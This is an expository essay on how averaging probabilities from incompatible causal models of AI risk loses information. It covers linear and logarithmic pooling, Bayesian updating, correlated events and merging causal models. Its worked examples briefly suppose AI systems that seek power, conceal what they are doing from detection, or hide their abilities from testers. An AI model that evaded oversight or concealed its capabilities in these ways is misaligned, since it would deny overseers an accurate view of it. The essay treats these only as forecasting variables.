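# When averaging incompatible world models destroys information about AI risk

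## The question, and what averaging and extending a model mean

Estimates of AI risk are often a single probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so forecasters derive it from an account of how AI systems, companies and governments will behave. Some of these accounts are incompatible. A forecaster who finds several of them plausible may report a weighted average of their probabilities. Such averages often do well on questions with known outcomes. It is less clear whether they suit rival accounts of AI risk, because an account contains much more than the probability derived from it. The alternative is to extend one account until it also explains whatever made its rivals plausible.

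An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. One forecaster uses Model A, in which advanced AI systems tend to seek power and institutions do not catch this in time, and estimates the probability of catastrophe at 0.40. Another uses Model B, in which AI is an ordinary technology whose failures get caught, and estimates it at 0.02. A colleague who cannot choose between the models weights them equally and gets 0.21. Neither forecaster believes that number, which is about half the real risk if Model A is right and about ten times the real risk if Model B is right.

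### World models, causal models and incompatibility

A world model is a person's or program's account of how the relevant part of the world works, from which forecasts follow. It may be little more than a bundle of hunches. A causal model is a world model in the form of variables and the rules by which some of them determine others. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, gives the standard notation, in which every variable V has an equation of its own:

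Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ, Uᵢ for outside influences that the model leaves unexplained, and fᵢ for the rule connecting them. We can use these rules to work out the effects of interventions. To find out what happens when somebody sets a variable X to the value x, we replace the equation for X with X = x, leave the other equations unchanged and work out the consequences. Looking up the cases in which X happened to equal x can give a different answer. For example, firms that test their AI systems heavily might have few accidents because they are careful in other ways, and forcing a careless firm to test might then achieve very little.

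Two models are incompatible when they give conflicting rules for the same variable, so at most one can be right about it. Suppose Models A and B describe the same institutions and AI systems but conflict over detection. In Model A, detection gets worse as the systems grow more capable, because a capable system can hide what it is doing. In Model B, detection gets better with use, because operators learn from every failure.

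The pair has real counterparts. In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology", and another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Members of both camps later wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together. They found that their forecasts for the next few years overlapped a good deal, but their causal accounts differed. Both sides regard alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend, as unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think other means of control will help manage the effects of AI, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects those means to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects six theses of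 the rival view, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that control without alignment is enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a middle position is available. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe the two views as different causal understandings of how technology affects society, and warn that anyone who mixes them may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They therefore think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

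Two people may accept the same variables and the same arrows between them and disagree only about a parameter, such as how strongly one variable affects another. A structural disagreement is about which variables there are and which of them affects which. Kaptein's example is a government training scheme whose participants find work more often than other people. The training may help them, or people with good prospects may be the ones who sign up, in which case expanding the scheme would not increase employment. Setting the effect of training to zero in the first explanation does not produce the second, because it leaves the correlation unexplained.

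Kaptein nevertheless recommends averaging here. On this view, an agency that is 60% confident that training causes employment should weight the policies that the two structures imply by 0.6 and 0.4, rather than act as though the likelier structure were certain. The gain is largest when the structure is in doubt, the structures imply very different effects, and mistakes about the size of the effect have serious consequences. This is a sound argument for hedging a decision, but the average can be a poor prediction of the effect. Suppose that training raises employment by ten percentage points if it works. The average effect is then six points, but a randomized trial would find an effect near ten or near zero, and rarely one near six.

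Both structures may also be wrong. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) lists the uncertainty that comes from having many models separately from structural uncertainty, by which it means the gap between a model and the real system. Putting Models A and B side by side deals with the first but may not address the second.

### The two common averages

A mixture is a set of separate models, each with a weight. For the two forecasters, the mixture is "Model A, 0.5; Model B, 0.5". Reducing it to one number requires a pooling rule, and two such rules are the most common in the literature.

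The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average. With probabilities p₁ to pₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that are not negative and sum to one,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, illustrate averaging with three climate experts who put the chance of a given rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the average is 0.5. For Models A and B, the equally weighted average is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21.

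The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average. It multiplies the probabilities that the different sources give to each possible outcome x, after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales:

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

The constant c makes the results sum to one across all outcomes. For an event that either happens or does not, this is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Model A's odds are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.667, and Model B's are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The square root of their product is about 0.117, or a probability of about 0.10. With the same models and weights, switching to this average halves the answer.

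The gap comes from how the two rules treat small probabilities. If Model B's forecaster had said 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the linear pool would have moved from 0.21 to 0.20, while the logarithmic pool would have dropped from 0.10 to 0.01. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity in favour of logarithmic pooling, because experts' low probabilities should be taken seriously. The choice of rule matters less when the probabilities are moderate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes a meteorologist with three models that give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is about 31%.

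The linear pool has the more natural justification for someone in the colleague's position. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online forum essay, argues that if one of several models is roughly correct and you have no idea which, you should assign the arithmetic average of their probabilities. On that reading, 0.21 is a perfectly good probability to bet with. The logarithmic pool does better in other situations, for instance when extreme forecasts tend to come from people who have seen more of the evidence. One reader of the essay simulated such a case and found that averaging log odds did better.

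### Three things people call averaging

So far each model has given a single probability. A forecast can also be a quantity or a whole distribution, and "averaging" can then mean operations that give very different results.

Suppose two forecasters predict the year in which AI systems will be able to do most office work. Both forecasts are bell curves, one centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of two years and the other on 2060 with a standard deviation of five. Averaging the two point forecasts gives 2045.

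Averaging the distributions with a linear pool gives a curve with two humps. Its mean is also 2045, yet it puts only about 0.2% of its probability between 2043 and 2047. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, shows that the variance of a linear pool is the average of the individual variances plus a term for how far apart the means are. Here the second term accounts for nearly all of the variance, so the pool still shows the disagreement that the point average hides. Other ways of averaging distributions also hide it. Averaging the forecasters' quantiles, median with median and so on, gives one narrow hump around 2045, in years that neither forecaster thinks likely. A logarithmic pool gives a single hump near 2034, closer to the more confident forecaster.

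Averaging the assumptions inside models is different from averaging their final probabilities. Suppose the forecaster with Model A reaches 0.40 by multiplying a 0.5 chance that AI systems seek power by a 0.8 chance that nobody catches them, and that the corresponding chances in Model B are 0.2 and 0.1. Averaging the inputs gives 0.35 and 0.45, and their product is about 0.16. This is lower than the 0.21 from averaging the final probabilities because both chances are high in Model A and low in Model B, and averaging each input separately ignores that correlation.

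The inputs also may not measure the same thing. "Nobody catches them" refers to systems that conceal their aims in Model A, but to ordinary faults that somebody overlooks in Model B. Ecologists have the same problem, because parameters often change meaning between models with different structures. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) calls the average of such parameters nonsensical, although it recommends averaging the models' predictions. Banner and Higgs (2017), in *Considerations for assessing model averaging of regression coefficients*, note that statisticians developed model averaging to combine predictions, but that researchers now often use it to average coefficients, the numbers inside the models.

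### Extending a model instead

Extending a causal model means adding variables or mechanisms until it also explains what a rival model explains. Someone who starts from Model A might add the conditions under which institutions do catch failures, so that a single set of rules determines when detection works and when it fails. The extended model's value for detection then varies with circumstances, rather than being a compromise between the two models' values. Its forecast can also fall outside the range of 0.02 to 0.40, which no average of the two models' forecasts can do.

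Statisticians who combine models have said they would prefer something close to this. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) write that ideally one would form a larger "bridging model" that includes the separate models as special cases. They average instead because building the larger model can take a lot of conceptual and computational effort. The effort may be greater for AI risk, because few of the rival accounts exist as equations.

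### Why people average anyway

Another reason to average is that it hedges against picking the wrong model. We can score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, so lower is better. If catastrophe comes, Model A scores 0.36, Model B 0.96 and the linear pool 0.62. If it does not, the scores are 0.16, 0.0004 and 0.04. In both cases the pool scores better than picking a model by coin toss would on average (0.66 and 0.08). It never scores better than the right model, but the colleague does not know which model that is.

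Averaging can also cancel errors. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its true weight. Cancelling works best when the guesses fall on both sides of the true value. According to the review, this rarely happens with forecasting models, because they tend to share data and methods. It cannot happen for a single yes-or-no event if the true value is taken to be the outcome, 1 or 0. Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.02 are both too low if catastrophe comes and both too high if it does not. The review gives another reason for averaging that does apply to such an event. Different forecasts may each hold part of the relevant information, and any one model may be wrong in a way its user cannot see.

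Modesty is another reason to average. A forecaster who learns that an equally informed colleague holds a different world model has some reason to doubt their own, and Dietrich and List mention such disagreements between peers as one occasion for pooling. They also ask what status the pooled opinion has. It may be a compromise, which members adopt when acting for the group while keeping their own views, or a consensus, which they all take on as their own belief. If a committee reports 0.21 as a compromise, its members still hold Models A and B, but those models are lost if everyone comes to believe 0.21 and forgets the rest.

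Averaging destroys information because many different sets of models yield the same average, so nobody can recover the set from it. With equal weights, any two probabilities that sum to 0.42 average to 0.21, whether they are 0.40 and 0.02, 0.30 and 0.12, or 0.21 from two forecasters who agree. With unequal weights, the average is also 0.21 if a model giving 0.97 has a one-in-five chance of being right and a model giving 0.02 has a four-in-five chance. These are very different states of opinion, and they call for different research and perhaps different policies.

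If a report publishes both the linear and the logarithmic pool to enough decimal places, a reader who knows there were two equally weighted models can solve for their probabilities, 0.40 and 0.02. But the reader still has no rule for how detection works, so cannot calculate how far either probability would move if a government passed a new safety law.

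## What probability theory says an average keeps and loses

Some decisions depend only on the average probability. Suppose the colleague who weights Models A and B equally, and so puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.21, can buy a pension for 75. It will be worth 100 if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. Its expected value is 60 under Model A and 98 under Model B, which average to 79. Using the pooled probability directly also gives 100 × (1 − 0.21) = 79. Since this is more than the price, the colleague should buy, and doesn't need the two models' separate estimates to decide.

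This works because expected utility is linear in probability. Write u(a, C) for the payoff of an act a if catastrophe comes and u(a, N) for its payoff if none does. With weights wᵢ and probabilities pᵢ,

Σ wᵢ [pᵢ u(a, C) + (1 − pᵢ) u(a, N)] = p̄ u(a, C) + (1 − p̄) u(a, N)

where p̄ is the linear pool. The separate probabilities drop out and only their average remains. For this to hold, the payoffs must depend only on the act and on whether the event happens, and no act may change the event's probability. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, separates uncertainty within a model, about what will happen if it is true, from uncertainty across models, about which one is true. Ordinary expected utility converts the second kind into the first and so ignores the difference.

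The result also depends on using expected values. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, show that it fails for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases and the standard measure of market risk in banking regulation. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and the worst cases are the worst tenth, catastrophes fill that whole tenth under Model A and a fifth of it under Model B, so the shortfalls are 1 and 0.2. Their average is 0.6, but the shortfall calculated from the average probability of 0.21 is 1. Averaging shortfalls therefore makes two models that disagree look safer than two that agree on 0.21. Van Oosten and Wang prove that this happens in general. Their remedy is to average the models under various shifted sets of weights and judge an act by its worst result, with larger shifts for more cautious people.

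A person may also dislike not knowing which model is right. Denti and Pomatto, in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms for a well-known way of representing this dislike, in which a function φ transforms the expected utility under each model before averaging. If φ is the square root, the pension is worth about 77.8 to the colleague, but it would be worth 79 if both models put the risk at 0.21. A strict maximizer of expected utility would value it at 79 in both cases.

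The linear pool has two other merits. If everyone gives an event the same probability, so does the pool, and the pooled probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, present the theorem that only linear pools have both properties. The logarithmic pool has neither. In their example, two people agree that the chance of no rain is 0.5 but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling their opinions logarithmically gives a 0.52 chance of no rain if the options are heavy rain, light rain and no rain, but 0.5 if they are just rain and no rain.

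### When an act changes the risk

The pension does not affect the chance of catastrophe, but people who ask for estimates of AI risk often want to reduce that risk. Suppose the danger in Model A comes from misaligned systems, and the small danger in Model B comes from people misusing AI. A funder can pay for alignment research, which would halve the risk if Model A is right, or campaign for a rule against misuse, which would halve the risk if Model B is right. Each option would do nothing if the other model is right.

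The research lowers the average to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. The rule lowers it to 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.205. The research therefore removes twenty times as much risk as the rule, but nobody could work that out from the original average of 0.21. If the misuse model had given 0.40 and the misalignment model 0.02, the average would still have been 0.21, but the rule would have removed twenty times as much risk as the research.

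Averages are still enough for choosing between the two projects if somebody calculates one for each. The funder needs only those two numbers, 0.11 and 0.205. Similarly, if a panel published its pooled risk under each of ten policies, a government would have enough information to choose among those ten. To assess an eleventh policy, the government would have to go back to the models.

### When evidence arrives

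Suppose testers discover that an AI system has been hiding its abilities, and that this discovery is four times as likely under Model A as under Model B. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability of the discovery under that model, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Equal weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If the discovery leaves each model's risk estimate unchanged, the average risk rises to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.324.

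Someone who knows only the average cannot make this calculation, because the discovery favours one model over another. Multiplying the odds of catastrophe by four, which gives a probability of about 0.52, would be correct only if the discovery were four times as likely in worlds heading for catastrophe as in other worlds. If both models had given 0.21, the probability would still be 0.21 after the discovery.

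Albert Madansky proved a theorem in 1964 that covers this case. As Elkin and Pettigrew present it, averaging two updated forecasts gives the same result as updating their average only if one forecast has all the weight, both gave the evidence the same probability, or both give the event the same probability after updating. None of these conditions holds for Models A and B. If both forecasters update on the discovery and the colleague averages again with the same equal weights, the average stays at 0.21.

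The obvious response is to change the weights, and a 1968 theorem by Howard Raiffa shows how. Each forecaster's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence, which is how 0.5 became 0.8. Elkin and Pettigrew think we should want the weights to change this way anyway. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one who thought a horse had probably won yesterday and one who thought it had probably lost. When both read that it won, the one who expected the win deserves more weight. They conclude that Madansky's theorem may not be a serious objection to linear pooling.

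The logarithmic pool needs no such adjustment, provided its weights sum to one and everyone interprets the evidence the same way. Suppose both forecasters accept that a warning sign is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The logarithmic pool rises from 0.10 to about 0.32, whether they update before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 0.40 if they update first and 0.52 if they pool first.

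The same evidence often means different things under incompatible models. A year without reported AI incidents is reassuring under Model B, but under Model A it may be a sign that the systems have become better at hiding. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016), a paper on building large statistical models from smaller ones, limits the advantage of logarithmic pooling to models that have different starting beliefs but the same likelihood, meaning the same rule for how probable the data are. Models A and B have different likelihoods for a quiet year, so this argument for logarithmic pooling does not apply to them.

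The logarithmic pool is so sensitive to low estimates that one forecaster can veto an event by giving it zero probability, which brings the pool to zero however sure the others are. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents this veto as an advantage, since it lets any member of a group rule out an outcome they detest. It seems a bad property for estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because one overconfident optimist could remove the risk from the forecast.

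### Which rule fits which situation

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right rule for combining forecasts depends on how the forecasts were produced. The colleague thinks that either Model A or Model B is true, and in that case the right rule is the linear average, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues. Multiplying the odds is right when two calibrated forecasters start from a shared prior of one half and each see a separate piece of evidence about the same event. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 then combine to 0.63, compared with an average of 0.55. The geometric mean of the odds is right when, for instance, both forecasters are repeating the same evidence.

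The choice of rule would matter a great deal for Models A and B. Multiplying the odds that correspond to 0.40 and 0.02 gives a risk of about 0.013, which is lower than either estimate, because the rule would treat both as independent evidence against catastrophe. Tammet and colleagues simulated worlds in which each rule is correct and measured the loss from using the wrong one. They found that a yes-or-no test can hide the mistake. Several rules put the combination of 0.3 and 0.8 above one half, so they lead to the same decision at that threshold even though their probabilities differ widely. Decisions about AI risk usually depend on much lower thresholds.

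When opinions arrive one at a time, their order can change the result. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025), a reader who gives a claim a probability of 0.4 meets a columnist who gives it 0.8, and moves to the midpoint, 0.6. A second columnist then says 0.2, and the reader ends at 0.4. If the reader had met the columnists in the opposite order, the result would have been 0.55. Order doesn't matter if the reader multiplies odds instead. It also doesn't matter if the reader averages but keeps count of how many opinions each number contains and weights it accordingly, which gives about 0.47 here. *Compositional Boundaries for Density Fusion* (2026) proves a converse. Consider rules that keep a running total of the weights and always land between the two opinions, at a point determined only by the weights. Among these, the linear pool is the only one for which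 order never matters.

### Two disasters instead of one

Now suppose the forecasters are estimating smaller disasters, one at each of two AI companies. Each disaster has a probability of 0.40 in Model A and 0.02 in Model B, and the disasters are independent within each model. The chance that both happen is 0.40² = 0.16 in Model A and 0.02² = 0.0004 in Model B, and the average of these is 0.0802. Squaring the pooled probability of 0.21 for each disaster gives 0.0441, little more than half as much.

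The disasters are independent within each model but not for someone who is unsure which model is right. If the first disaster happens, the probability of Model A rises from 0.5 to about 0.95, and the probability of the second disaster rises from 0.21 to about 0.38. The error from ignoring this dependence grows with the number of companies. With ten companies, the mixture gives a 41% chance of no disaster, because Model B may be right. Treating the ten disasters as independent events with a probability of 0.21 each gives 9%.

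The gap between the two answers has a simple formula. If the models give probabilities pA and pB to the first event and qA and qB to the second, and Model A has weight w, then

P(both) − P(first) × P(second) = w(1 − w)(pA − pB)(qA − qB)

For the two companies this is 0.25 × 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.0361, the difference between 0.0802 and 0.0441. The difference is zero only if one model has all the weight or the models agree on the probability of at least one of the events.

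Robert Laddaga used this fact in 1977 as an objection to averaging probabilities. He argued that if every expert regards two events as independent, the group should too, since people usually determine from theory which events are independent before they estimate any probabilities. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, replied with a theorem suggesting that this demand is too restrictive. It covers rules for three or more mutually exclusive outcomes in which the group's probability for an outcome depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and an outcome that everyone gives zero stays at zero. Such a rule preserves independence only if it copies the opinions of a single member. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, reports that, with a few exceptions, no rule for averaging the opinions of equally weighted peers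 preserves independence in every case.

Lehrer and Wagner also doubted that independence is worth preserving. Someone who gives probabilities for each horse in a race may have made "horse a or b wins" independent of "horse b or c wins" by accident, and would not care if the two were dependent in the group's probabilities. This argument is less convincing for the two companies, because their independence is part of the causal account. Lehrer and Wagner accept that independence can matter in cases such as repeated trials.

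A better answer for the two companies is that the colleague should give up independence, because a disaster at one company is evidence about the other if nobody knows which model is right. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) notes that the logarithmic pool keeps independent variables independent. Elkin and Pettigrew set a stricter test, covering every pair of events that one can define, and no logarithmic pool passes it unless one person has all the weight. For the two companies, the pool gives each disaster a probability of about 0.10 and both together about 0.011, which is 0.10 squared apart from rounding. After a disaster at the first company, the pool's forecast for the second is therefore still 0.10, whereas someone unsure whether Model A or Model B is right should have moved to 0.38.

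### Uncertainty within and between models

As with forecasts of a date, the variance for a yes-or-no event splits into a part within the models and a part between them:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the total variance. The first sum on the right is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between them. For Models A and B, the total is 0.1659, of which 0.1298 is within the models and 0.0361 is between them. If forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the outcome, learning which model is right would improve the score, on average, by the between-model variance, so that variance is a rough guide to the value of finding out.

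The total depends only on p̄, so for a yes-or-no event the variance of the pooled forecast reveals nothing about disagreement. These three mixtures all have an average of 0.21 and a total variance of 0.1659:

| Mixture | Variance within models | Variance between models | Risk after evidence four times likelier under the first model | Chance of both disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 and 0.21, equal weights | 0.1659 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.0441 |
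| 0.40 and 0.02, equal weights | 0.1298 | 0.0361 | 0.324 | 0.0802 |
| 0.97 with weight 0.2, 0.02 with weight 0.8 | 0.0215 | 0.1444 | 0.495 | 0.1885 |

The last column applies each model's probability to both company disasters. In each row, the chance of both disasters is 0.0441 plus the variance between models. Disagreement between the models makes research valuable and also makes disasters more likely to happen together, but the average leaves out both effects.

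For a quantity such as a date, the pooled distribution gets wider when forecasters disagree, but the extra width may not be justified. *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2019) finds that the disagreement in a linear pool adds no information about forecast errors beyond the forecasters' own stated uncertainty. It proposes a combination that leaves disagreement out, which forecasts much better in some of its simulations and applications. This result may not carry over to AI risk, because Models A and B disagree about how detection works, whereas two economists can disagree about next year's inflation because of noise in their estimates.

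### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Averaging can also lose calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is not calibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight.

Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each see an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecasts 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated. When both forecast 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the event happens 94% of the time because two separate clues point the same way. The average is too low because it is the same as if both forecasters had seen a single clue. This is one reason people who combine forecasts often push the result towards 0 or 1. Ranjan and Gneiting do this by passing the average through an adjustable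 curve.

According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that mixing two calibrated distributions always gives an uncalibrated one, usually because it is too wide. In an example from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), three equally good forecasters have an average variance of 3.5. The variance of their linear pool averages about 4.2, but the squared error of its central forecast averages only about 2.8. The extra width can help if the forecasters are overconfident. Wang and colleagues note that linear pooling may then improve calibration, although the pool can stay overconfident if the forecasters are too alike.

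An estimate of 0.21 can still be well calibrated. If a thousand planets look the same to the forecasters, and Model A is true on half of them and Model B on the rest, about 210 will have a catastrophe. A forecast of 0.21 for every planet is therefore calibrated, while a forecast of 0.40 or 0.02 for every planet is not. The theorem is about calibrated forecasters with different evidence, whereas here at least one forecaster has the wrong model.

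### Keeping the models

The best defence of averaging is that a mixture that keeps its components loses none of this information. The figures of 0.11 and 0.205 for the two projects, 0.324 after the discovery and 0.0802 for the two disasters are all linear averages. They are correct because the probabilities were calculated within each model before being averaged. The information is lost only when someone reduces the mixture to 0.21 and discards the components.

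Some statisticians go further and deny that the failures matter even then. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that no formula can both commute with updating and give consistent results when we merge categories. The linear pool fails the first test and the logarithmic pool fails the second. Dennis Lindley and others answered that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so it need not behave like one. That reply is fair for a panel that publishes 0.21 as a summary of its members' opinions, but it does not help the colleague, who has to act on the number and revise it when new evidence arrives.

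Keeping the components also means keeping more than their probabilities and weights. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02, equally weighted, are enough to calculate the variance between the models. Calculating the effect of alignment research also requires knowing how the risk arises in each model, and calculating the effect of the testers' discovery requires knowing how likely that discovery was under each.

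The full models may also show that the weights are wrong. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man consults two professors he has never met about whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks each for the probabilities of four combinations of where Nixon lives and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The complete answers make it obvious that one professor should get all the weight. Their probabilities for New Jersey alone would not have shown this, and a linear pool uses only those. Likewise, an estimate of 0.02 or 0.40 may look reasonable until someone reads the account of AI that produced it.

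## When causal models can be merged and when they cannot

The colleague could instead try to combine Models A and B into one. Whether this is possible depends on the models' equations, and philosophers and computer scientists have worked out fairly exact conditions for it.

A small example shows what the equations add. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, borrow a story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Let ST and BT equal 1 if Suzy and Billy throw and 0 if they don't, and let BS equal 1 if the bottle shatters. The equation for the bottle is

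BS = max(ST, BT)

If somebody stops Suzy, ST is 0, but Billy still throws, so the bottle still shatters and BS is still 1. Saving the bottle means stopping both of them. A diagram with an arrow from each thrower to the bottle doesn't show this, because the arrows would be the same if it took two rocks to break the bottle, and then stopping Suzy would be enough. People who agree on every arrow can therefore still disagree about what to do.

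### Voting on arrows

Agreeing on the arrows is hard enough. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that consults three experts about rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine. All three think that rainfall affects yields, but they disagree about the rest:

| Expert | Causal chain |
|---|---|
| 1 | yields → famine → conflict |
| 2 | famine → conflict → yields |
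| 3 | conflict → yields → famine |

Suppose the agency takes a majority vote on each arrow. Two of the three experts accept the arrow from yields to famine, two accept the one from famine to conflict, and two accept the one from conflict to yields. The majority's model therefore contains a loop in which famine indirectly causes itself, although no expert believes in a loop. If the agency accepts only unanimous arrows, the loop disappears, but only the arrow from rainfall to yields remains, so the agency has no account of famine.

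Bradley and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They set four conditions for a rule that turns individual sets of arrows into a group's set:

- The rule accepts any combination of loop-free models.
- The group's model never contains a loop.
- Whether the group accepts an arrow depends only on who accepts that arrow, and the rule is neutral between accepting and rejecting it.
- No single person's model always becomes the group's model.

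With three or more variables, no rule meets all four conditions, because the third requires a separate decision on each arrow, while the ban on loops makes whether one arrow is allowed depend on the others. For example, a model with arrows from yields to famine and from famine to conflict cannot also have one from conflict to yields. Copying one person's model would avoid loops, since that model already has none, but the fourth condition forbids it.

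Voting never produces a loop if everyone agrees on the order of events and that causes come before effects. This partly fits AI risk, since companies train a system before they release it, although institutions also influence how companies train the next one. A group can also avoid loops by requiring a large majority. With m variables, the share of experts accepting an arrow must exceed (m − 1)/m, which is three quarters for the aid agency's four variables. Or the group can decide on the arrows one at a time and let earlier decisions limit later ones, but then the result depends on the order of the decisions, and whoever sets that order can exploit this.

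Voting on each arrow separately can also hide agreement about indirect effects. Bradley and colleagues describe a group whose members all believe one variable affects another, but through different intermediate variables. No single arrow gets much support, so the group's merged model may show no connection between the two. The same could happen to a panel on AI risk whose members all think advanced AI is dangerous but disagree about how the danger would arise.

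Once a group has settled on its causal arrows, Bradley and colleagues recommend pooling the experts' probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The agency can then give climatologists more weight on rainfall and political scientists more weight on conflict. This method also preserves any independence that all the experts accept for the same causal reasons, which pooling complete probability distributions generally does not. But pooling each link separately gave 0.16 for Models A and B earlier, while averaging their final probabilities gave 0.21.

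Experts who reject the group's arrows may not know how to answer the questions either. When asked "how likely is conflict if yields are low?", someone who thinks that famine causes conflict, and that yields do not, could treat low yields as evidence, as the result of an intervention, or as part of a model they accept for the sake of argument. Bradley and colleagues leave open how to derive the last kind of answer from an expert's own model.

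### Merging compatible models

Alrajeh and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by merging only compatible models. They also reject the demand for neutrality between accepting and rejecting an arrow. Their compatibility test is stricter than comparing arrows because it also uses the equations.

For each variable that appears in both models, one model has to "dominate" the other. Take a detailed model, a simpler model and a variable C that they share. The detailed model dominates on C if it meets three conditions:

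1. The direct causes of C in the simpler model are also its nearest causes in the detailed model, ignoring any variables that the simpler model lacks. The detailed model can therefore add steps in between.
2. In the detailed model, outside influences reach C only through those causes.
3. Whatever values we give the other shared variables, C comes out the same in both models.

A looser version replaces the last two conditions with a requirement that the models agree about C only while any background factors that one expert left out keep their default values. Two models are fully compatible if, for every shared variable, one of them dominates the other, though it need not be the same one each time. The merged model takes the equation for each shared variable from the model that dominates on it and keeps the original equations for all other variables.

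One example comes from research on domestic violence. In one expert's model, arrest policy affects the amount of violence, violence affects whether the victim calls the police, and calls affect arrests. In a second expert's model, violence leads directly to arrests, and arrests affect repeat violence through legal penalties and the offender's social ties. The models share two variables, violence and arrests. The first expert's model has more detail on both, so the merged model uses its equations for them and adds the second expert's account of what follows an arrest. The merged model can then be used to estimate how arrest policy affects repeat violence, since each expert's model covers only part of that path. The experts supplied only diagrams, so this merge assumes that their equations agree.

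Alrajeh and colleagues prove that any statement about one model's variables, including one about the effect of an intervention, is true in the merged model exactly when it was true in the original, as long as the background factors have their default values. The merged model has no loops, and the order of merging does not matter.

The drawback is that many pairs of models fail the test. One expert may think that conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, while another may think that it causes famine directly. Neither model is a more detailed version of the other, so they cannot be merged. Models A and B also fail, because they give different values for detection in the same circumstances.

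### Confining a conflict to one part

When two models fail the full test, it may still be possible to merge parts of them. Alrajeh and colleagues show this with two models of radicalisation in American prisons, which they built from published descriptions of Camp Hill in Pennsylvania and the Texas prison system. In both models, radicalisation depends on order in the prison, the boundary between the prison and radicalising communities, and missionary leadership inside the prison.

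Given suitable default values, the Pennsylvania model dominates on the boundary and on missionary leadership. The models conflict on order. In the Pennsylvania model, order depends on corruption among staff, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam. In the Texas model, it depends on rapid growth in the number of inmates, the use of inmates to keep order, and deprivation. Neither model dominates on order because they have none of these causes in common.

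The two experts may not really disagree, since they may have studied different things. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore define a weaker kind of compatibility, which lets the merged model keep all six causes of order. But neither expert has described what happens to order under some combinations of these causes, such as when staff are corrupt and the number of inmates is also growing fast. The merged equation leaves such combinations blank, and a conclusion counts as true only if it holds however the blanks are filled in.

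Another option is to split each model into four smaller ones, covering order, the boundary, missionary leadership, and how these three produce radicalisation. The two small models of the boundary are fully compatible. Merging them shows that rules about prisoners' street clothing, or about religious leaders' freedom to hold services, would affect the boundary in both places. If radicalisation requires all three factors, these rules would affect it too. A prison authority could act on this without settling the argument about order.

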